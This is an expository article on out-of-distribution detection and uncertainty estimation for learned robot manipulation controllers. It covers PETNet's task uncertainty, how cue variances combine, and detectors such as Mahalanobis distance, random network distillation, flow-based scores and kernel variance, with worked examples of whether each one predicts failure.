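# Out-of-distribution detection for learned robot controllers: testing with inappropriate and synthesised demonstrations whether uncertainty flags failures

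## Learned controllers, unfamiliar inputs and failure

Out-of-distribution detection for robots is the attempt to recognise when a robot's controller has received an input unlike its training data. The controller, or policy, turns what the robot senses and a description of the task into motor commands. Most recent controllers for manipulation, the handling of objects with an arm and a gripper, are neural networks that learn to do this from recorded examples. Such a network returns a command for every input, and the command looks much the same whether or not the training data prepared the network for the situation. Researchers therefore compute a separate uncertainty score, which should be high when the controller is unreliable, and test it on inputs chosen or altered to make the controller fail.

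### Learning from demonstrations

A demonstration is a recording of a person or a robot performing a task. When it serves as training data, it holds what the cameras and joint sensors registered at each moment and what the robot did next. The simplest way to learn from such recordings is behaviour cloning. The network receives a recorded observation and predicts an action, and training shrinks the gap between the prediction and the recorded action. Matsushima, Kondo and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Task Uncertainty for Safe Meta-Imitation Learning*, write the loss for one task as

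$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \pi(o_t, z) - a_t\rVert^2$$

where $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$, $a_t$ the demonstrator's action, $\pi$ the controller, $z$ a list of numbers that stands for the task, and $T$ the number of steps.

This loss covers only situations that the demonstrator encountered. During a rollout, which is one attempt at a task from start to finish, the controller's own actions determine its next inputs. In an example from the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a slightly misaligned grasp can produce a view that no demonstration contains. The next prediction is then likely to be worse, and the arm drifts further from the demonstrations. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) treats this drift as a form of covariate shift, a change in the inputs between training and use. So a controller can encounter unfamiliar inputs even if the room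 has not changed, and a low error on the demonstrations does not guarantee that the robot completes the task.

A demonstration can also serve as a cue that tells a trained robot what to do. Matsushima and colleagues study robots that have practised many tasks and then receive one or a few demonstrations of a new one. In their tasks, the cue shows which of two objects on a table the robot should push to a goal area. The objects stand in different places in each trial, so the robot has to infer the target rather than replay the motion. Training therefore pairs the cue with another recording of the same task. One network computes $z$ from the cue, which contains images but no actions, and the other recording supplies the observations and actions for the loss above.

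The two uses differ in that training data change the network's weights, while a cue is an input and leaves them unchanged. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) illustrate the use of a cue in *In-Context Learning for Robots* with a packing robot that can already grasp every part but needs a demonstration to learn the order. Like any input, a cue can be bad. Given an ambiguous cue, a robot may "perform wrong with confidence", as Matsushima and colleagues put it, so their controller, PETNet, attaches a measure of uncertainty to $z$.

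### Controllers that take written instructions

In many current general-purpose controllers, a written sentence serves as the cue. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs actions. The controller in *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a typical layout but is unusually large. A vision-language model, whose 552 billion parameters are kept fixed, processes the images and the instruction. A smaller network, the action head, learns from robot demonstrations to convert the result into movement.

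VLAs usually predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, all at once. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household manipulation tasks, ScaleVLA predicts 16 steps, executes eight and then predicts again from new images. An error during those eight steps goes uncorrected until the next prediction.

Many VLAs generate the chunk by flow matching. Training blends random noise $\epsilon$ with a demonstrated chunk $A$ in varying proportions, and the network learns the direction from noise to chunk, $A - \epsilon$. At run time the action head starts from fresh noise and follows the learned directions until it reaches a chunk, which takes four steps in ScaleVLA. *SmoLSTM* (2026) explains that this method is useful because several action sequences may suit the same scene. A network that learns to output a single best guess tends towards their average, so if a robot could reach around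 a bottle on either the left or the right, the averaged motion would hit the bottle. Flow matching can produce different valid sequences from different starting noise.

These controllers have no built-in way to decline to act. Each demonstration begins with a task and ends when the task is complete, so the data contain no examples of a robot staying still because it has nothing to do. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six trained controllers an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen, from 200 starting positions per controller. All six began moving the arm in every episode, and five completed a task nobody had requested in between 30.5% and 94.0% of episodes. An observer therefore cannot tell from the robot's movement whether it has a usable instruction.

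### Unfamiliar is not the same as failing

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike those in the training data. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) points out that the field has no agreed precise definition, and describes two ways of thinking about the problem. In the first, the inputs in use come from a distribution, $P_\text{test}$, that differs from the training distribution, $P_\text{train}$. The second concerns a particular trained model and its domain of competence, the region where its individual predictions are reliable. The two views can give different results, because even if $P_\text{test}$ equals $P_\text{train}$, a model may do badly on a rare case that its finite training set hardly covered, and a model that generalises well may cope with inputs from outside the training distribution.

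For a robot the practical version of the distinction has four cases.

| | The robot succeeds | The robot fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | The green cup from the demonstrations goes into the box | The same green cup on the same table, but the grasp slips |
| **Unfamiliar input** | A black cup, absent from the demonstrations, goes into the box all the same | The plate stands in a new place, and the robot sets the bowl down where the plate used to be |

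The cups and the misplaced bowl come from *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026); the slipping grasp is an invented example. Lee and Har trained a real arm on 50 demonstrations with a green cup. In one evaluation set, 10 of 30 rollouts with that cup failed. In another, 30 of 50 rollouts with a black cup that was new to the controller succeeded. This single, fairly simple experiment therefore produced cases for all four cells of the table.

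How often an unfamiliar input leads to failure depends heavily on what has changed. Lee and Har also ran $\pi_{0.5}$, a flow-matching VLA, on LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes. They used four groups of tasks, with 500 rollouts per group for each kind of change. When objects had a new colour, texture or size, the controller still succeeded in 97.8%, 93.6% and 84.8% of rollouts in three groups and in 66.6% in the fourth. When objects were in new positions, it succeeded in only 11.0% to 43.8%. If a detector predicted failure for every altered scene, most of its alarms would therefore be false for the changes in colour, texture or size but correct for the changes in position.

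Whether a robot fails also depends on its controller. ScaleVLA completed 96.1% of the ordinary LIBERO tasks and 45.1% of those that Yu and colleagues took from LIBERO-PRO. Their versions with smaller vision-language models completed at most 31.3% of the LIBERO-PRO tasks. On the Goal tasks with altered objects, these smaller versions succeeded in 37.6% to 44.2% of rollouts, while Lee and Har recorded 84.8% for $\pi_{0.5}$. The two teams trained and tested differently, so the figures do not rank the controllers, but they suggest that the image alone does not determine whether the robot will fail.

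A detector that measures only resemblance to the training data makes errors in two cells of the table. It raises an alarm for the black cup, which the robot handles well, so the robot stops or calls for a person unnecessarily. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) describe this as a general weakness of pure OOD detectors in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*. The detector also misses the failure when the grasp slips in a familiar scene. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) acknowledge a similar gap in their own score, which they compute from the opening view of a task. Some scenes may look simple and still be hard, for instance because of complicated contact between objects.

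### Two kinds of uncertainty

Some of the spread in a controller's predicted actions is harmless. Römer, Kobras and colleagues mention a robot that may pick up any of three objects first, or grasp an object from the side or from above. This variability is aleatoric uncertainty, which more data would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little relevant training data. A controller trained without two-handled mugs may predict inconsistent grasps for one, and demonstrations with such mugs would reduce this uncertainty.

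For an action $a$, an input $x$, training data $D$ and network weights $\theta$, Lee and Har give the standard split of the variance:

$$\operatorname{Var}(a \mid x, D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\operatorname{Var}(a \mid x, \theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{\theta}\big(\mathbb{E}[a \mid x, \theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The averages run over all weight settings that remain plausible given the data. The aleatoric term is the spread of actions within each plausible model, averaged across models. The epistemic term measures how much the models' average actions differ.

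Suppose only two models are plausible, with equal weight, and write $-1$ for a grasp from the left and $+1$ for a grasp from the right. For a familiar mug, each model picks left half the time and right half the time. Each model's actions have mean 0 and variance 1, so the aleatoric term is 1 and the epistemic term is 0. For a strange mug, one model always picks left and the other always picks right. Each model's variance is 0, so the aleatoric term is 0, but their means are $-1$ and $+1$, so the epistemic term is 1. The total variance is 1 in both cases, so it can't distinguish a free choice from missing knowledge.

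The split can miss disagreement between models. If one model alternates between $-1$ and $+1$ while the other always outputs 0, both means are 0 and the epistemic term vanishes, although the models disagree. Variance is a poor summary when the valid actions fall into separate groups, and several later scores replace it. The formula also measures uncertainty about the action, not its outcome. A familiar green cup may still slide out of the gripper even if every plausible model favours the same grasp.

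### Measuring whether a score predicts failure

To test whether a score is informative about failure, researchers run the robot many times, record the score, and mark each rollout as a success or a failure. Three measures are common in these evaluations.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen failed rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, with a tie counting as half. If two failures score 0.9 and 0.4, and three successes score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, there are six ways to pair a failure with a success. The failure at 0.9 scores higher than all three successes, and the failure at 0.4 scores higher than two of them. The failure therefore scores higher in five of the six pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and scoring every failure above every success gives 1.

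A working robot needs an alarm level, which AUROC does not use. Researchers often set this level as a conformal threshold computed from recorded successes. Balanced accuracy measures the result by averaging the share of failures flagged and the share of successes left unflagged. In the example above, an alarm level of 0.45 flags one of two failures and leaves two of three successes unflagged, so balanced accuracy is (0.50 + 0.67)/2, or 0.58. Raising the level to 0.6 increases balanced accuracy to 0.75, while AUROC stays at 0.83 because the scores have not changed. Averaging the two shares matters when failures are rare. In the LIBERO-PRO group with 97.8% success, an alarm that never sounded would be correct in 97.8% of rollouts but have a balanced accuracy of only 0.5. That group contains only 11 failures in 500 rollouts, so any measure of how well a score catches them is based on very few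 cases.

Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings and runs from $-1$ to 1. If four tasks, ordered from least to most uncertain, have success rates of 90%, 60%, 70% and 20%, the correlation between uncertainty and success is $-0.8$, because the two orderings are nearly opposite. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues use this measure across tasks and reverse the sign, so that higher values are better. It measures something different from AUROC. A score may rank tasks correctly by difficulty and still fail to identify which attempt at a given task will go wrong.

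Lee and Har's cup rollouts show that an uncertainty score can correctly identify an input as unfamiliar and still give little information about whether the robot will fail. This is the central difficulty for every such score. If we pool the 30 green-cup and 50 black-cup rollouts, a hypothetical score of 1 for a black cup and 0 for a green one detects unfamiliar cups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. To test the same score as a predictor of failure, we can pair each failed rollout with each successful one. The score is higher for the failure in 400 of the 1,500 pairs and tied in 800, which gives an AUROC of 0.53, hardly better than guessing. The calculation depends on how many successes and failures Lee and Har put in each set, and a real score takes many values, so it can also reflect how strange each moment of a rollout is.

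## Uncertainty about which task a demonstration shows

A robot that pushes objects reliably can still push the wrong one if its cue does not make clear which object the user meant. Task uncertainty is uncertainty about which object that is. It depends on the cue, so a system can compute it before the arm moves and request another demonstration if it is too high. Matsushima and colleagues designed PETNet (Probabilistic Embedding over Task-space Network) to estimate task uncertainty, and knew of no earlier discussion of the concept for robots that learn new tasks from cues.

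### From a cue to a distribution over tasks

PETNet consists of two neural networks. The first, the task embedding network, processes the cue. In the pushing tasks a cue is a video of 100 colour frames, each 125 by 125 pixels, but the network receives only the first and last frames, stacked into one image with six colour channels. Four convolutional layers, which respond to local patterns in an image, and three fully connected layers reduce these 93,750 numbers to 20. Ten are means and ten are variances, one pair for each dimension of the task vector $z$. For a cue $\tau^{(c)}$ and network weights $\theta$,

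$$p(z \mid \tau^{(c)}) = \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2), \qquad (\mu, \sigma^2) = f(\tau^{(c)}; \theta)$$

The result is a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution over task vectors. Its mean is the network's estimate of the task, and its variances are the task uncertainty.

The first and last frames are enough for this benchmark because the last one normally shows which object ended up in the goal area. The network receives only these two frames, so it assigns the same variances to any two videos that share them, however differently the arm moved in between. For tasks where the motion matters, Matsushima and colleagues suggest a recurrent network, which can process a whole sequence.

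The second network is the controller, $\pi(o, z; \phi)$, with its own weights $\phi$. It takes the current camera image, the joint angles and velocities, the pose of the arm's end and the task vector, and outputs a torque for each of the arm's seven joints.

In each training step, the algorithm draws a batch of tasks and, for each task, a cue and a separate recording. The task embedding network computes the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of a Gaussian from the cue, and the algorithm samples a task vector from this Gaussian. The controller uses the vector to predict the actions in the recording. The algorithm then averages the behaviour-cloning loss over the batch and updates both networks by gradient descent.

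Gradient descent can adjust the variance only if the gradient of the action error can be computed with respect to it, which a random draw would normally prevent. PETNet therefore uses a standard method, described in papers including *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* (Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra, 2014). The algorithm draws noise $\epsilon_k$ from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 and sets $z_k = \mu_k + \sigma_k \epsilon_k$. Once the noise is drawn, $z_k$ is a differentiable function of $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$, so gradient descent can adjust both to reduce the error.

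At test time, the task embedding network processes the cue once. The algorithm uses the mean as the task vector for the whole rollout, without sampling, and reports the variance as the task uncertainty. At each step, the controller receives a new observation and outputs an action. The variance does not affect these actions or change during the rollout, so it cannot indicate a problem that begins after the arm starts to move.

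### Results on simulated pushing

The benchmark comes from *One-Shot Visual Imitation Learning via Meta-Learning* (Finn, Yu and colleagues, 2017). It consists of the pushing tasks described earlier, with simulated objects that vary in shape, size, texture, mass and friction. Each task has a pair of objects, one of which is the target. Matsushima and colleagues used 769 tasks for training and validation and held out 74 tasks with other objects. Each task has six demonstrations used as cues and six used to compute the loss. The robot attempts each held-out task six times, for a total of 444 rollouts. An attempt succeeds if the target stays in the goal area for at least 10 of 100 time steps. Random commands succeed in 0.45% of rollouts.

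Matsushima and colleagues compare PETNet with two earlier methods. One is Finn and colleagues' MIL, which adapts the controller by changing its weights. Training finds initial weights from which a single gradient step on a cue produces a good controller for that task. A video without actions provides no action error for computing this step, so MIL also learns a substitute loss for such cues. MIL succeeded in 85.81% of rollouts when cues included the arm's states and actions, and in 66.44% when they were video only.

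TecNets, which James, Bloesch and Davison (2018) presented in *Task-Embedded Control Networks for Few-Shot Imitation Learning*, is PETNet's direct predecessor. It converts the cue into a single task vector of length one, with no variance. An embedding loss groups demonstrations of the same task: the vector $s$ of a demonstration must be closer to its own task's vector than to any other task's, by a margin of 0.1. The penalty for each other task is

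$$\max\left(0,\; 0.1 - s \cdot s_{\text{own}} + s \cdot s_{\text{other}}\right)$$

If the similarity is 0.90 to its own task and 0.85 to another, the penalty is 0.05. TecNets also has two control losses. One measures action errors on separate recordings, as PETNet's does, and the other, the support loss, measures them on the cue demonstrations.

| Controller | Success rate | Successes in 444 rollouts |
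|---|---|---|
| TecNets, all losses | 77.25% | 343 |
| PETNet | 72.52% | 322 |
| TecNets without the support loss | 70.72% | 314 |
| MIL, video-only cues | 66.44% | 295 |
| TecNets without the embedding loss | 58.56% | 260 |

The counts follow from the percentages. Matsushima and colleagues call the version of TecNets without the support loss the fairer comparison with PETNet, because the support loss requires the actions in the cue demonstrations and PETNet trains without them. Training without these actions makes sense if a person will perform the cue, since a video of a person contains no robot actions. In a note under their table, Matsushima and colleagues give a different reason, that the full version of TecNets also used the robot's internal states in its cues. But James and colleagues state that their task embedding network received only images, so only the argument about the support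 loss holds.

PETNet's lead in that comparison is eight rollouts, or 1.8 percentage points. If all rollouts were independent, two equally good controllers would typically differ by about three points by chance, so this lead does not show that PETNet is better. Its deficit of 4.7 points against the full version of TecNets is also weak evidence that it is worse.

Matsushima and colleagues conclude that estimating uncertainty does not harm performance. They also suggest that probabilistic inference helps to organise the task vectors, since PETNet does well without an embedding loss and TecNets does not. In a two-dimensional plot of 15 randomly chosen tasks, the means for the same task formed groups, even for held-out tasks, which supports the view that the means encode the task. It is less clear that the sampling is responsible, because the rates for TecNets come from the original publication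 and the two systems also differ in the length and scaling of the task vector and in the type of network unit. Retraining PETNet with every variance fixed at zero would test this more directly.

### Why the variance might rise on a strange cue

To be useful, task uncertainty must be high for cues that show no clear task. Matsushima and colleagues measured a larger average spread on synthesised cues of this sort, but their training loss does not explain the result. They compute the loss only on cues from the dataset, and it has no term that rewards high variance on other cues.

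A short derivation shows how the loss affects the variance on the training cues. It is reasoning from the stated loss, not a published result about PETNet. Take one recorded step with observation $o$ and action $a$, and let $r = \pi(o, \mu) - a$ be the error that remains when the controller uses the mean. Expanding the squared error to second order around $\mu$ and averaging over the sampled task vectors gives

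$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \pi(o,z) - a \rVert^2 \;\approx\; \lVert r \rVert^2 + \sum_{k=1}^{10} \sigma_k^2 \left( \left\lVert \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial z_k} \right\rVert^2 + r \cdot \frac{\partial^2 \pi}{\partial z_k^2} \right)$$

The first-order terms vanish because the samples fall equally on both sides of the mean.

The first term in the brackets is the squared sensitivity of the action to dimension $k$ of the task vector, so it is never negative. If the action depends on $z_k$, noise in $z_k$ disturbs the action, and training can reduce the loss by shrinking $\sigma_k^2$. For a controller that outputs $2z$, a variance of 0.04 in $z$ adds $2^2 \times 0.04 = 0.16$ to the expected squared error, whatever the correct action is.

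The second term multiplies the leftover error by the curvature of the controller's response. This product can be negative, and if it outweighs the sensitivity, a larger variance reduces the loss. Suppose the controller outputs $z^2$, the demonstrated action is 1 and the mean of $z$ is 0. The sensitivity at the mean is 0, the leftover error is $-1$ and the curvature is 2, so the bracket equals $-2$. The exact expected loss is $1 - 2\sigma^2 + 3\sigma^4$, which falls from 1 at zero variance to 2/3 at a variance of 1/3.

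In this example the network could do better still by moving the mean to 1, where the error is zero without any variance. More generally, if the network could place each mean freely, zero variance would always be optimal, because the average loss over sampled task vectors cannot be lower than the loss at the best single vector.

Even when a cue is ambiguous, squared error is lower for a confident compromise than for a spread of actions that covers both tasks. Suppose half the recordings for a cue require the action $+1$ and the other half $-1$. A controller that always outputs 0 has a squared error of 1. One that chooses between $+1$ and $-1$ at random is right half the time and off by 2 otherwise, so its average squared error is 2. The remaining error can favour variance only if the network, which uses the same weights for every cue, fails to move the mean to a better value.

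Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, use the same kind of expansion for variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a Gaussian and reconstruct it from a sample. They point out that a network with piecewise linear units has zero curvature almost everywhere. PETNet has such units, so its response to $z$ consists of linear pieces joined at kinks. When the variance is small, the samples usually stay on one piece, so the leftover-error term disappears and only the pressure to shrink remains. A larger variance makes the samples cross kinks, and curvature can matter again.

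*Data Uncertainty Learning in Face Recognition* (2020) supports the prediction that variance shrinks. Chang, Lan and colleagues trained a network that, like PETNet, outputs a mean and a variance and passes a sample to the next stage. They argue that classification loss alone leads to a small variance for every image, so they add a Kullback–Leibler (KL) term, which penalises distance from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The average predicted spread was 0.26 without the penalty and 0.52 with a penalty weight of 0.01. At a weight of 1 it reached 0.95, but accuracy on one face-matching benchmark fell from about 97% to 64%. Because the variance did not shrink to zero without the penalty, an unpenalised network may retain differences between inputs.

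The KL term gives variance a clearer meaning. Let $c_k$ be the bracket in the expansion, averaged over the recordings for a cue, and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. For a fixed mean, the variance that minimises the approximate loss is

$$\sigma_k^2 = \frac{\beta}{\beta + 2c_k}$$

provided that the denominator is positive. Kumar and Poole derive a matrix version for their model. With $\beta = 0.1$, a dimension with $c_k = 0.45$ gets a variance of 0.1, and one that has no effect on the actions gets a variance of 1. If a training cue carries no information about the task, the penalty draws the whole distribution towards the standard Gaussian. PETNet's stated loss corresponds to $\beta = 0$, for which the formula gives zero variance whenever $c_k$ is positive.

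Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, use a KL term in PEARL, a related system that infers a task from an agent's own trial and error. Oh, Murphy and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Uncertainty with Hedged Instance Embedding*, train image representations with a related objective and find that ambiguous images produce a wider spread. But the penalty applies only to training inputs, so it cannot guarantee a high variance on an unfamiliar one.

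PETNet's larger variance on strange cues is therefore a property of the trained network that needs testing for each kind of cue. The network may have learned to lower the variance in response to features that ordinary cues share, such as an object in the goal area, so a cue without those features would keep a higher variance. The network could just as well output a low variance on some other strange cue, and nothing in training would have corrected it.

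The expansion also suggests a harmless cause of high variance. If the controller's actions hardly depend on dimension $k$, training does little to shrink $\sigma_k^2$, so a large value need not indicate doubt about the target. Averaging over the ten dimensions gives this dimension the same weight as one that determines which object the robot pushes. The variance also has no fixed scale. If every mean and standard deviation were ten times larger and the controller divided its task vector by ten, the robot would behave identically, but every variance would be 100 times larger. An alarm level chosen for one trained copy of PETNet may therefore be wrong for another.

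### Combining several cues

A user who receives a request for another demonstration will expect it to help. To combine cues, Matsushima and colleagues multiply their Gaussians and rescale the result, which is again a Gaussian. Its precision, or inverse variance, is the sum of the individual precisions. For $N$ cues and one dimension of the task vector,

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{\sigma_n^2}, \qquad \mu = \sigma^2 \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\mu_n}{\sigma_n^2}$$

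A cue with a variance of 0.04 has a precision of 25. Two such cues combined have a precision of 50 and a variance of 0.02. The formula for the combined variance does not include the means, so the variance is the same whether or not the cues agree.

Suppose a task vector near $-1$ stands for the left object and one near $+1$ for the right. If both cues have a mean of $+1$, the combined mean is $+1$ and the lower variance is reasonable. If one has a mean of $-1$ and the other $+1$, the combined mean is 0, which stands for neither object, and the combined variance is still 0.02. The reported task uncertainty has halved even though the demonstrations contradict each other. Similarly, if one video gives a cue with a variance of 0.04, five copies of it give a combined variance of 0.008, although the last four add no information.

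Matsushima and colleagues found that the average standard deviation fell as they supplied more cues, and concluded that more demonstrations reduce task uncertainty. The formula for combining the variances largely guarantees this result, because the combined variance is always lower than the smallest individual variance. With equal variances, the standard deviation falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, even for an untrained network. This fall therefore cannot show that the additional cues made the task clearer.

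Multiplying the Gaussians is sensible if each cue supplies independent evidence about the same task and each variance matches the strength of that evidence. PEARL, by Rakelly and colleagues, uses the same rule during training, so the individual Gaussians are trained to work in combination. PETNet samples from a single cue's Gaussian during training and multiplies Gaussians only at test time, so its training does not test whether the combined variance is appropriate.

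Success rates are better evidence than the standard deviation that more cues help. With five cues instead of one, MIL's video-only success rate rose from 66.44% to 70.50%, and TecNets' rose from 77.25% to 80.86%. Matsushima and colleagues report how more cues affect PETNet's standard deviation, but not its success rate.

A score for several cues could also include the distance between their means. One way is to treat the cues as equally likely alternatives and compute the variance of their mixture, which is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the means. In the example with the two objects, this gives 0.04 if the cues agree and 1.04 if they contradict each other. A drawback is that the variance stays at 0.04 however many agreeing cues the user supplies.

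## Scores that measure how unfamiliar the input is

PETNet's training does not force its variance to rise when a cue is unfamiliar. A more direct method is to score how much each new input differs from the training data. Researchers usually fit this score after training the controller and leave the controller unchanged.

Measuring distances between raw camera images works poorly because a slight shift of the camera changes almost every pixel, while a missing screw changes only a few. Most of these scores therefore use a representation $\phi(o)$, a list of numbers that part of the controller's network computes from the observation $o$. Two observations count as similar if their representations are close together.

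### Distance to cluster centres and to a mean

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, adapted a clustering score from earlier work on robot fleets and named it PCA-kmeans. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the training representations vary most and discards the others. The k-means algorithm then sorts the projected data into 64 groups and stores the centre $c_j$ of each. At run time the same projection $P$ applies to the new observation, and the score is the distance to the nearest centre:

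$$s(o) = \min_{j}\,\lVert P\phi(o) - c_j \rVert$$

The PCA projection can hide important changes in the input. If the lighting was the same in every demonstration, the direction that encodes lighting has almost no variance, so PCA may discard it. A plain distance also ignores the width of each group, so the same distance may be ordinary in a broad group and extreme in a tight one.

The Mahalanobis distance measures each deviation from the mean relative to the spread of the data in that direction. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.1. An input 2 units from the mean along the first feature has a squared Mahalanobis distance of $(2/2)^2 = 1$, while an input 1 unit away along the second has $(1/0.1)^2 = 100$. The second input therefore scores as more unfamiliar, even though its Euclidean distance from the mean is smaller.

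Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, apply this distance to the features just before the last layer of a VLA, which converts them into actions. In a flow-matching controller these features depend on the random starting noise as well as on the scene. The detector therefore draws one noise sample, keeps it for good, and reads the features at the first step of the flow. Every action chunk is pure noise at that step, so the fixed sample is not itself unusual. The network has a separate feature vector $f_i$ for each of the $H$ actions in the chunk. One pass over the fine-tuning data gives a mean $\mu_i$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$ for each position, and the score at run time is

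$$s(o) = \max_{i \in \{1,\dots,H\}} \,(f_i(o) - \mu_i)^\top (\Sigma_i + \lambda I)^{-1} (f_i(o) - \mu_i)$$

The small constant $\lambda$ keeps the matrix inverse stable. Because the score is a maximum over positions, one unusual position is enough to raise it. Fitting requires access to the fine-tuning data but no further training. Extracting the features for $\pi_{0.5}$ on one task took about an hour.

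A single mean and covariance describe one cluster of points, but training data may form several. If half the training inputs have a feature value of $-1$ and half have $+1$, the mean is 0 and the variance is 1. A new input at 0, where there are no training data, gets a score of 0, while every training input gets 1. Seligmann and colleagues also acknowledge that their detector can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because the features and actions may both look normal.

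### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) uses two networks and stores no training points. The target network $g$ has random weights that never change, so its outputs are arbitrary but fixed. The predictor network $f_\theta$ learns to reproduce these outputs on familiar data. The score is the error that remains:

$$s(o) = \lVert f_\theta(\phi(o)) - g(\phi(o)) \rVert$$

On an unfamiliar input the predictor has had no practice, so its error is usually larger.

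FIPER, a failure predictor by Römer, Kobras and colleagues, applies RND to the output of the controller's own image and state encoder. The predictor network has six layers and the target network has four, so the predictor has enough capacity to match the target on familiar data. FIPER trains the predictor network on successful rollouts, 50 for each simulated environment and 10 for each real task. An input is therefore familiar if it resembles what the robot encountered when it succeeded, which may differ from what the demonstrator encountered. FIPER also sums the scores over a window of recent steps, because controllers often recover from briefly unfamiliar inputs. The version of RND that Xu and colleagues tested also receives the predicted actions, so an unusual action in an ordinary scene can raise its score.

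It is not obvious why failing to imitate a random function should measure uncertainty. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, give a mathematical reason. They compare RND with an ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. If all the networks have the same architecture and their width grows without limit, then for one output

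$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f_\theta(x) - g(x))^2\big] = \operatorname{Var}\big[h(x)\big]$$

where $h(x)$ is the output of a randomly initialised ensemble member after training. The expectation on the left runs over the random starting weights of both RND networks.

In this limit, the ensemble's variance depends on the training inputs but not the training outputs, so replacing every demonstrated action with a wrong one would not change it. In this idealised case, even an ensemble measures only how well the data cover an input. The theorem makes RND plausible but does not guarantee its behaviour on a robot, because real networks have finite width and learn features from the outputs, and FIPER's two networks differ in size.

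RND can miss an unfamiliar input if the predictor's and target's outputs are close there by chance. This is less likely when the networks have more outputs. Zanger and colleagues derive a distribution for the mean squared error of a network with $K$ outputs, from which it follows that the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/K}$ times the average, or 141% of the average for one output and 20% for 50.

### Density under a learned flow

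The main score in FAIL-Detect, the system of Xu and colleagues, is logpZO. It uses flow matching in the opposite direction to a VLA's action head and turns observations into noise. With $O$ for an observation (image features and the robot's state), $Z$ for Gaussian noise and $r$ for the share of noise in the blend, the training rule for the network $v$ is

$$O_r = O + r(Z - O), \qquad v(O_r, r) \approx Z - O$$

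At run time, a single step from the new observation gives an estimate of the corresponding noise, and the score is its squared length:

$$\hat Z = O + v(O, 0), \qquad s(O) = \lVert \hat Z \rVert^2$$

The flow should map familiar observations to where Gaussian noise is likely and unfamiliar ones further out. Xu and colleagues measure likelihood in the noise space because computing the density of the observation itself requires another term, for how much the flow stretches or compresses space. That term is hard to estimate in many dimensions.

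Using a single step changes what the score measures. This follows from the training loss and is not a result in their paper. At $r = 0$ the blend is just the observation, with none of the noise. Because the noise averages zero, the output with the lowest squared error is $-O$. A perfectly trained network would therefore give $\hat Z = 0$, and a score of 0, for every familiar observation. In practice logpZO resembles RND, because the network learns to negate familiar observations and the score measures how badly it does this on a new one. If the network learned to negate every input, the score would be 0 for unfamiliar observations too.

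Following the flow in many small steps would avoid this problem and give a proper noise estimate, but the squared length of that estimate can still miss unfamiliar observations. In 100 dimensions, Gaussian noise typically has a squared length of about 100, so an unfamiliar observation mapped to the origin would score 0, below almost all familiar ones.

### Kernel variance

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, compare a new input with individual training points. Let $z$ be its representation after rescaling. The similarity of two representations is

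$$k(z, z') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z' \rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 with distance. The bandwidth $\ell$ sets how quickly it falls. With $K$ for the matrix of similarities among the training points and $k_z$ for the list of similarities between $z$ and each of them, the kernel variance is

$$u(z) = 1 - k_z^\top (K + \lambda I)^{-1} k_z$$

This is the variance of a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar values. Observing the function at the training points reduces the variance nearby. The formula does not use the observed values, so the score can be computed without the demonstrated actions or any record of success. The constant $\lambda$, called the ridge, accounts for slight noise in each observation and keeps the variance above zero.

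With a single training point, $K$ is 1 and the formula reduces to

$$u = 1 - \frac{e^{-d^2/\ell^2}}{1 + \lambda}$$

where $d$ is the distance to that point. A ridge of 0.001 gives these values:

| Distance from the training point | Kernel variance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 |
| Half a bandwidth | 0.22 |
| One bandwidth | 0.63 |
| Two bandwidths | 0.98 |
| Three bandwidths | 1.00 |

A second training point, one bandwidth away on the opposite side, lowers the variance from 0.63 to 0.35. The variance also flags inputs in a gap between training points, which a score based on a single mean can miss. With training inputs at $-1$ and $+1$ and a bandwidth of 0.25, the variance at 0 is almost 1.

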